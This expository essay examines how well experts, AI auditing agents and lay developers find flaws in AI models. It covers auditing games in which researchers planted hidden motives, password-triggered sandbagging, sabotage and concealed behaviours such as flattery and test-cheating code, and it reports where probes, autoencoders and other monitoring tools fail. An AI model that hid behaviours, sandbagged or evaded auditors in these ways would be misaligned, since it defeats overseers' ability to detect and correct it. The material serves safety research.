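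*Anatomy of Post-Training* has seventeen authors, so it is better evidence about specialists with exceptional access than about a crowd. Leon Bergen, one of the main authors, told Ai2 that the team could change one part of the training process and compare the result with the official models, so it did not have to guess which part caused an effect. Downloading the weights alone would not have allowed this. Smaller teams can also benefit from the same openness. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how a doctoral student and a co-author traced the model's social reasoning back to training documents.

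The training data may also be easier for a crowd to inspect than the model is, because anyone who can read can compare two responses. At one minute per pair, one person would need about 4,300 hours to read Dolci, but a thousand people could finish in an afternoon. They might notice the pond stories and the fictional pretexts, but they would find it harder to tell which pairs change the model's behaviour, the step that required Goodfire's tool.

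### How model flaws differ from software bugs

The diminishing returns and shared blind spots that the software studies found should affect any kind of search. Other findings from those studies depend on features of software that models lack.

There is often no agreed specification for how a model should behave, so two reviewers can see the same behaviour and disagree about whether to report it. Goodfire calls the pond stories very unwelcome, but another developer might think that refusing to write a silly, harmless story was the real flaw. By contrast, everyone who reviewed Braz and colleagues' holiday program would have agreed, once someone pointed it out, that an employee shouldn't be able to buy minus five days. The detection rates from the code-review experiments, such as 65 per cent for the textbook vulnerability, are therefore a poor guide to how many people would recognise a model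 flaw.

A model flaw is also a tendency, which can't be traced to a line of code. If a model gives a bad answer 5 per cent of the time, someone who asks 20 times has only a 64 per cent chance of seeing it. It can also be unclear where one tendency ends and another begins. Suppose Petra reports that her model gives in to customers, and a teacher reports that the same original model accepts wrong sums from confident pupils. They may have found one flaw or two. If two reviewers each report ten flaws and five match, the capture-recapture formula estimates 20 flaws in total. If a stricter reader counts only two matches, the estimate is 50. This ambiguity weakens any method that relies on counting defects, including the comparisons of vulnerable and other files in the Linux kernel.

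Code reviewers could also read the actual program, whereas a developer who reads an SAE's features sees an approximation of the model and may see flaws the tool introduced or miss real ones. This weakens Raymond's point that users who can see the source write better reports. If Petra attaches a graph to her report, the developer must first check that the graph is right.

Once OpenSSL's developers knew about Heartbleed, they could fix it by adding a length check, without changing the rest of the program. Correcting a model usually requires retraining it, which changes many behaviours at once and may create new flaws. Easier fixes, such as adding an instruction or turning up a neuron, may treat only the symptom. Raymond's expectation that the fix will be obvious to someone is therefore much less reliable for models. Goodfire knew which data encouraged the invented links but still couldn't get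 rid of them all.

OpenBSD became safer because people spent 22 years removing vulnerabilities from code that changed slowly, but companies often replace an AI model within months. If model flaws took as long to find as the vulnerabilities in Alexopoulos and colleagues' study, which lasted 1,501 days on average, reviewers would find only about 11 per cent of them in a model's first six months. The rest would disappear with the old model or pass unnoticed to its successor. Flaws in training data can easily pass on because developers reuse datasets, so removing bad examples from a popular dataset could prevent the same flaw in future models.

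## Experiments in which auditors search models for planted flaws

Goodfire's search of Olmo 3's training data turned up several flaws, but nobody knows how many it missed, because nobody has a complete list of the model's flaws. In an auditing game, the organisers train a model to have a particular flaw, then ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can measure how often auditors succeed and whether a given tool helps them. But the auditors in the main games were specialists or AI agents, and the flaws were artificial, so we can conclude less from the results about someone like Petra.

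### Expert teams

Anthropic's Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one of these games in 2025, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, the organisers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study had supposedly found 52 preferences shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The organisers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

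The model does whatever it expects a reward model to score highly, which explains oddities such as chocolate in an omelette recipe. To win, an auditor has to discover this shared cause, not just notice one of the oddities.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. With so few teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20 and 99 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success in the earlier work on this game depended crucially on access to the model's training data. That data contained the invented Oxford study, and anyone who found it had most of the answer. A developer who has only a model's weights cannot search the training data for such a document.

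The experts did much worse in a second game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations studied sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test). One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team could give any of the models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

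The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, so three of their four flags were false. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct answers. The auditors had relied too heavily on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the harmless models behaved in ways that looked suspicious.

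White-box evidence was more promising in this game, but the auditors found it hard to trust. They used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it is being deceptive. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but double negatives also triggered them.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors still got only two of the five right. Removing the flaw was easier than finding it, which fits Torvalds's remark that finding a problem is the bigger challenge.

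Taylor and colleagues point out that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, cannot give reliable detection rates. The models may also have been harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident, because another team trained them to fool the auditors.

Auditors do better when a model does not hide its flaws. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. One person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of two harmless models.

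### Pooling the findings of AI auditors

Expert auditors are scarce, and each can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore tested an investigator agent, an AI system that audits another model on its own, on the hidden-motive game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13 per cent of the time, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

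This is close to a direct test of the many-eyes claim, since the only change was to add more auditors and a way of combining their work. The gain is large, but smaller than it looks, because four independent attempts would have been enough to reach Anthropic's result, provided that somebody recognised the correct answer whenever it appeared. If each agent succeeds 13 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43 per cent. "Many" agents presumably means more than four. With ten, at least one would find the answer 75 per cent of the time, and with twenty, 94 per cent.

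The shortfall probably arose because some agents found the motive but the pooling step failed to pick their answer out from the wrong ones. If there were ten agents, this happened in almost half of the cases where at least one had the answer. Shared blind spots are a less likely explanation, because all the agents started from the same state and examined the same model, so each had the same 13 per cent chance, and one agent's failure did not change another's chance. The calculation assumes that each pooled agent worked as long and as well as an agent on its own.

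Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, and people then had to review the many transcripts it produced that might be concerning.

The 13 and 42 per cent figures may be somewhat inflated because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, although it took steps to avoid tailoring the agent too closely to that game.

### The design of AuditBench

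One hidden motive in one model is a narrow basis for judging a tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to provide a broader one. It consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a medium-sized open-weight model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

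The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. At first the models often admitted to the behaviour. In Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, document-trained models did so on about 51 per cent of test prompts and demonstration-trained models on about 9 per cent.

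The researchers therefore trained every model to stop confessing, again in two ways. The milder method trained the model on conversations with the confessions removed. The stronger method also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and cut the confession rate to 1 or 2 per cent. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

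The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another AI model judged that at least one was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

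Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, because an agent can succeed with one correct guess and nine wrong ones. A developer who received that list would still have to work out which guess was correct.

### Success by tool

The black-box tools changed how the agent could prompt the target. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target wrote the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continued plain text outside any conversation. Each of these tools also had a scaffolded version, in which a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results. Another tool supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program that puts models through a range of risky scenarios.

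The white-box tools included SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity) and two kinds of steering. One kind of steering pushed the model towards honesty, and the other towards the internal activity that appears when someone has prefilled the start of a confession.

| What the agent had besides plain chat | Success rate |
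|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, but not everyone can use them. Most companies give outside developers something close to plain chat. Text completion and user sampling require the auditor to bypass the chat format, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. Petra could therefore use both, and publishing a model's weights can help even auditors who use only black-box tools.

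The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five white-box tools, compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

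White-box tools helped only on the models that were already easiest to audit. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools (white-box and other kinds) than with plain chat, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

The black-box tools also led partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6 per cent of behaviours in document-trained models with the milder training, and 82.6 per cent in those with the stronger training. These models learned their behaviours from documents, so it makes sense that asking them to continue a document would bring those behaviours out. The tool's advantage was fairly modest on demonstration-trained models, and largely disappeared on the ones with the stronger training. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that white-box tools did not beat black-box ones in this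 experiment, but weaker evidence that scaffolded text completion would find a flaw that arose by accident.

### Tools that suited particular behaviours

The averages don't show some large differences between behaviours. One group of models was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. On the document-trained version with the milder training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 of 16 with SAE features and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. The SAE features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the model about AI policy.

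If the true chance of success with plain chat is 1 in 16, it would take about 11 plain-chat agents to match one agent with SAE features, and about 32 to match one with activation oracles. These estimates are rough because they rest on a single plain-chat success, but they suggest that a suitable tool can help far more than extra auditors, as an expert did with a hard software defect. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which are not interpretability tools, also succeeded in 15 of 16 runs each.

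No white-box tool helped the agent with the models that gave Anthropic staff only positive feedback. Plain chat rarely worked, because the agent had no reason to mention an employer. With scaffolded user sampling, the target wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked for Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated researchers from different companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

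AuditBench also includes models that agree with users even when they are wrong, a flaw much like the one in Petra's model. Across the four versions, the agent found this flaw in 17 of 64 runs with plain chat and 41 of 64 with Petri's transcripts. Petri made the agent worse at finding other behaviours. The agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with plain chat, but in only 37 with Petri. Petra would have done well to use Petri, but she could not have known that in advance, which is another reason to use a group of auditors with different tools.

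### The tool-to-agent gap

Some AuditBench tools produced good evidence that did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they ran each tool on fixed prompts without the agent and had another AI model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. They then compared these judgements with the agent's success rate when it had the tool. They give three possible reasons for the gap.

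Agents often didn't use the tool enough, and in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but agents with the plain version found those behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs. Both versions relied on the same technique, but the scaffolded one worked better because it generated many varied prompts at once and did not depend on the agent to think of them.

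Some tools produced misleading evidence that drew the agent away from better methods. Under honesty steering, models often falsely admitted to bad behaviour. The agent noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and spent its time on the false lead. Even on the easiest group of models, its success rate was 11 points lower with honesty steering than with plain chat.

Agents also failed to turn relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing code that outputs the answers the tests expect without solving the problem. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was cheating. Someone who already knows the behaviour can easily see that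 such a feature is relevant, but inferring the behaviour from the feature is much harder because the same feature would also fit a model that is merely good at programming.

In every run, the agent had access, the first of the five steps to a confirmed flaw. It failed at looking when it left the tool unused or followed a false lead, and at recognising when it misread what it found. A company that tests only whether its tool's output is accurate will therefore tend to overestimate how many flaws its customers will find.

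The raw output of AuditBench's white-box tools was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers filtered it in several stages, which they adjusted on 12 of the 56 models. For the SAE tool, they ran 50 prompts, took the 50 strongest features at each token, discarded features that concerned only grammar or formatting, and kept only the tokens whose features shared a theme. A developer who downloads an SAE would have to do this filtering themselves or use the unfiltered output.

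### Reruns with stronger agents

Haiku 4.5 is a weak auditor by the standards of late 2026, so a better agent might get more out of the same tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the hidden-motive game with the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also gave it a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into readable text.

Agents with the new tool could identify the hidden motive without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the tool to the answer, and read descriptions of the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Not needing the training data matters for users of open-weight models, who usually have only the weights. However, the researchers built the autoencoder from a copy of the altered model, whereas Petra could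 download one only for the original version of her model.

SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. In the 2025 experiments, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented Oxford documents and failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for the incriminating documents. Their own SAE, which was not trained on those documents, produced features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motive behind them.

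In the rerun, agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the data from the first stage. The invented study was in the first stage, but agents with all the data expected the cause of bad behaviour to be in the later stages and mainly looked there. Agents limited to the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. The autoencoder did not help them and was almost a distraction.

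The autoencoder helped the agents connect an odd habit to its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. If we count each habit as a separate flaw, the agents found very few more with it.

In later work on the same kind of tool, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the autoencoder information from several layers and positions in the text, and reduced the number of false claims in its descriptions. These changes improved its results on auditing-based tests, such as catching a model that had silently made something up. But training an autoencoder for longer sometimes made it worse at these tests, so a developer cannot assume that the longest-trained version is the best one to download.

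### Flaws that nobody planted

Software researchers have long objected that planted defects are easier to find than natural ones. The best evidence that this also applies to AI models comes from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), in which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected thousands of unexpected behaviours that open-weight models showed on their own, mostly in response to prompts from real users.

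To explain each behaviour, an AI agent edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short function that generates random numbers. When the agent renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30. The original names had misled the model by suggesting a range.

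Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test three tools: SAEs, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. A second agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents had only this text, while others could also use one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved the predictions.

The agents in this experiment were much stronger than Haiku 4.5. The main one was Claude Opus 4.8, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. A more capable auditor therefore won't necessarily be able to use what a tool shows.

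Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why these tools do better in auditing games. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave unusual activity inside the model. In one game, where a model had to keep a word secret, a successful strategy was to look for concepts that were active inside the model but absent from the conversation. Natural behaviours usually leave no such sign, because their cause is in the prompt. In the Gemma example, a tool might detect both the input names and the mistaken range, but the auditor would still have to work out that the names caused the mistake. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed a behaviour.

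Petra would face the same difficulty. A tool might show that her model had represented the customer as confident and was about to agree, but both would be true of many harmless conversations. She would learn more by rewriting the question in a neutral tone and comparing 30 answers to each version. An AI agent can carry out a full investigation of this kind for about $1 to $2, without access to the model's internals.

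The experiment has limits as evidence about finding flaws. The agents had to explain behaviours that someone had already noticed. They were not allowed to use steering, because changing the model's activity would have been too close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The experiment also covered only behaviours that a change of prompt can explain. Some questions, such as whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested, cannot be checked that way, and white-box tools may be most valuable for these questions.

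Interpretability tools have also had some apparent successes with natural flaws. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Output from their autoencoder suggested to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined this case and three others from the same paper, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A correct guess still needs checking, and the tool may have helped the researchers decide which guess to pursue first, but these cases do not establish that anyone needed the tool to think of the answer.

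*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that current mechanistic tools do not clearly help AI auditors. It cites work by Karvonen and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

### How the planting method changes the result

The way a flaw is planted can affect how easy it is to find, even if the model shows it equally often. *The Model Organism Lottery* tested this with three harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food. The researchers planted each habit in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that all versions of a habit appeared at similar rates. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but 16.3 per cent of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

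The most realistic method worked the habit into the preference data that a model would have trained on anyway. Activation oracles identified only 10.8 per cent of the habits planted this way. The flaws that Goodfire traced to Olmo 3's preference data arose through a similar process, so this lower figure may be a better guide to how often the tool would find flaws like those. But the experiment used very small models with trivial habits, and the exact percentages should not be expected to hold for larger ones.

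The tools also worked best when the researchers could compare the altered model with a version that lacked the habit. Petra could use the original model for this comparison, but only if it doesn't have the same flaw.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box auditors were much more successful with models that put their planted bias into words more often (the correlation was 0.79). A tool's measured success therefore depends partly on how often the organisers' models do this.

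The same issue affects comparisons between white-box and black-box tools. *Pando* (2026) varied whether models explained their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. White-box access helped only when a method could pick out the features that mattered to the decision. An auditing game will make interpretability tools look unnecessary if its models freely and truthfully explain themselves, and better than they are if its models have conspicuous internal traces.

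Planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, and an expert team worked to disguise the sandbagging models. The drink-driving answer, by contrast, was a natural flaw that any user could see by asking the question. Auditing games may therefore overestimate how well tools detect subtle natural flaws and underestimate how easily people notice obvious ones.

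The 35.5 per cent success rate is the share of runs in which the agent found the planted behaviour. Llama 3.3 had its own peculiarities before Sheshadri and colleagues planted anything, and they did not remove them. An agent that reported only one of these would have failed the test despite finding a real flaw, so the success rate may understate how often agents found flaws.

### AI agents as stand-ins for developers

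AuditBench's agent made mistakes that a busy, non-specialist developer could easily make with an unfamiliar tool. It left tools unused, trusted misleading output and missed the significance of good evidence. But Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggle in ways that people would not, for example by losing track of a long investigation. It concludes that results from agents are only limited evidence of which tools would help human auditors.

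The agent had an easier job than Petra in several respects. It knew that the model had a hidden behaviour, while she has no reason to suspect one, and Braz and colleagues' code reviewers did far better once someone told them what kind of problem to look for. The agent also received filtered output, could make ten guesses and had no other work to do. An agent's success rate may therefore overestimate how often a busy developer would succeed with the same tool.

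Petra has an advantage over the agent because she knows what the insurance policies cover. An auditor can recognise most of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattery, without knowing a particular trade. But if a flaw showed up only as a wrong answer about flood damage, Petra would recognise it much more easily than Haiku 4.5 would.

The agents were also far more alike than any group of developers. Sixteen runs of one model differ only by chance, so researchers can use them to study the effect of adding more auditors, but not the effect of adding auditors with different backgrounds, such as a claims handler, a teacher and a nurse. Raymond's argument for a large crowd relied on such differences between people. To test it, researchers would have to give the same models to people from many trades, with and without the tools, and count the distinct flaws each group found.

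## How non-specialists read the output of explanation tools

Researchers were studying how people read explanations of models long before AuditBench existed. Four of these studies are the most relevant to non-specialist developers. Together they involved more than 4,000 people, most of them laypeople, and tested earlier tools on much smaller models, such as one that predicts income from census data. None gave participants a feature browser, an attribution graph or a platform on which an AI agent runs the experiments. The studies therefore don't show how many flaws people like Petra find with today's tools, which would be the most direct evidence on the many-eyes claim.

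Measuring how people feel about an explanation would not fill this gap, because people can feel that they understand a chart and still miss the flaw it shows. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, is about how explanations written by a language model affect people's perceived understanding of charts about a model and their perceived trust in those charts.

### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

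Data scientists build models, so they should read charts from explanation tools better than most people. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each participant had a printed tutorial and one of two popular tools, SHAP or InterpretML. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, such as age and education. InterpretML builds a model from separate curves, one for each input, which users can plot and read.

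The researchers had tampered with the data. For a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000, they replaced the real age with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions therefore jumped at age 38. This was one of six problems that participants could notice:

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit today's world | 10 |
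| A few wrong predictions are too little to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| The age 38 stands in for missing values | 4 |
| Two inputs both record education | 3 |
| The bands for weekly working hours are arbitrary | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

Each person noticed 2.5 problems on average, yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

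The participants did better as a group, noticing all six problems between them. By the formula for independent reviewers, five people with these individual rates would together notice about 4.9 of the problems, much as Raymond would have predicted. But Kaur and colleagues had asked a question about each problem, such as how age relates to income, which directed everyone to the relevant part of the output. They also counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a discovery. In a real project somebody has to follow up the confusion, and some participants explained it away instead. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

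The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw scrambled charts, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important and vice versa. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they found the explanations about as reasonable and were about as willing to put the model into use. About two thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready for use. For each type of chart, fewer than 6 per cent could accurately say what the scores meant, and around half did not understand them at all.

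Some participants trusted the tools because they were free and popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". If people generally think this way, giving a tool to more users could also make each of them less critical of it.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the expectation that people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can read the model in full. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartment details and predicted prices, but only some saw how the model calculated each price, including the $350,000 it added for every bathroom.

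The model priced one invented apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's calculation stayed closer to this price than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had the same result. People who saw a simple two-input model were better at predicting what the model would do, but this did not help them notice when it was wrong.

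Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who could see the calculation again did worse than those who couldn't when there was no warning, but the two groups did about equally well when there was one.

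The researchers got much more out of the visible calculation than their participants did. They could see that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments that would fool it. They were looking for a weakness, while the participants were trying to estimate a price.

### Flaws that users do not suspect

A model can get the right answers for the wrong reason. Suppose one hospital prints its name on its X-rays, and most of its patients are young children. A model trained to estimate age from hand X-rays may learn to use the name instead of the bones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to have such flaws and tested whether explanation tools reveal them to someone who does not already suspect them.

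In the user study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, decided whether to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. They gave ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible misleading patterns. The table gives the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
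|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues correctly conclude that no tool led unwarned participants to reject the flawed model, but the tools may still have helped. These participants' median rating of the flawed model was 4 if they saw only predictions and 3 if they used any of the tools. A rating of 3 might prompt a careful company to investigate. The training images look least useful, since people who saw them also gave the sound model a 3.

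Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the flawed model. To get a score, the user has to name a concept, such as a text tag, and the tool estimates how much the model depends on it. Someone who has never thought of the tag will not test for it. In the code-review experiments, people were similarly much better at spotting a kind of flaw they had been told to look for.

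The highlighting tools also raised false alarms. On the hand X-rays, they often marked the hospital's tag even when the model did not rely on it. A user who already suspected the tag would have wrongly taken this as confirmation.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation tools may be able to detect unknown patterns of this kind, and proposes a way to compare how well they do so. A good score would show that the evidence is in the tool's output, but people could still overlook it, as AuditBench's agent often did.

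### Readers with and without an AI background

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared how 96 university students taking an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming responded to robots' explanations of their actions. Both groups watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in plain English, another only announced each move, and the third displayed numbers without labels.

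The numbers came from the robots' decision process, but nobody could have known what they meant. Even so, the odds of ranking the robot with the numbers highly were about 2.15 times as high among the AI students as in the other group. The AI students also considered it more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that both groups trusted numbers more than was warranted, and that the AI students did so to a greater degree.

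People liked the robot that gave reasons best overall. A language system wrote the robot's reasons by imitating how a person might explain the same moves, so they were plausible stories rather than records of how the robot decided. The readable descriptions from natural language autoencoders could also persuade people by sounding plausible.

The experiment measured opinions about robots and did not test whether people could find flaws. The students were also still learning. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were slightly more cautious about putting the model into use. People with a little training may therefore become comfortable with numbers before they learn to question them, although neither study followed the same people over time.

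### How browsing produces a false finding

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond. A scan divides the brain into many small regions, and if the analysis tests each one separately, a few will appear to respond by chance. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

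*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem and some deeper ones. Its simplest demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of trained ones, so the network has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through it and compared many measures of its activity with whether each review was favourable. Some of the correlations still passed the usual test of significance. The paper also cites Heap and co-authors, who found apparently meaningful SAE features in untrained networks.

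Someone who browses features makes hundreds of comparisons without thinking of them as tests. Suppose Petra looks through 1,000 features of her insurance model, one of which contributes to its habit of giving in to customers. She has an 80 per cent chance of finding that one suspicious. Each of the other 999 is harmless but has a 2 per cent chance of looking suspicious. For example, a feature labelled "fraud" might be active in many of her firm's emails because insurers write about fraudulent claims.

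On average, about 20 harmless features will look suspicious to her, along with 0.8 real flaws, so only about 4 per cent of her suspicions will be correct. Even if each harmless feature had only a 0.1 per cent chance of looking suspicious, she would still have a 63 per cent chance of suspecting at least one.

A stricter threshold would help in principle. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 features below 5 per cent, a statistician might allow each feature a false-alarm chance of only 0.05/1,000, or one in 20,000. But Petra is judging labels by eye and can't calibrate her suspicion that precisely.

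The problem of false suspicions gets worse with more users. A hundred people who each browse a different thousand features will have about 2,000 false suspicions between them. If they all browse the same thousand, many of them may wrongly suspect the same "fraud" feature.

### Checks that catch a false finding

Petra's first check should be to test her suspicions on new prompts. She found the features by looking at one set of conversations, where some were bound to stand out by chance. Next, she can steer the model with each feature that passes and see whether the answers change. Suppose a harmless feature has a 5 per cent chance of passing each check and the real one has a 90 per cent chance:

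| Stage | Real features left | Harmless features left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After browsing | 0.80 | 20 | 4% |
| After new prompts | 0.72 | 1.0 | 42% |
| After steering | 0.65 | 0.05 | 93% |

The checks turn a list that is almost entirely wrong into one that is almost entirely right, but they slightly raise the chance of missing the real feature. This assumes that a harmless feature that passes the first check is no more likely than any other harmless feature to pass the second. Testing 21 features on new prompts, at 20 minutes each, would take Petra about seven hours.

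A random baseline shows how impressive a finding would look if there were nothing to find. Petra might have 20 answers in which the model gave in to a customer and 20 in which it did not, and notice that one feature differs more between the two groups than any other. She can shuffle the answers between the groups at random, search all 1,000 features again for the largest difference, and repeat this B times. If k of the shuffled searches produce a difference at least as large as hers, the probability of getting such a result by chance is estimated as

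p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

If none of 20 shuffles matches her result, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. She has to search all the features again after each shuffle. Rechecking only the feature she picked would make the test far too lenient, because she picked it for having the largest difference among a thousand features.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that used a simple formula to predict from BERT's activity whether a film review was favourable. With the trained model, the predictions were far better than guessing at every layer. They also beat guessing with 100 randomised copies of the model, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better than those copies. Much of the information is in the review's words, and some of it remains even after they pass through a random network. If the researchers had compared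 the trained model only with guessing, they would have credited BERT's training with information that was largely in the text already.

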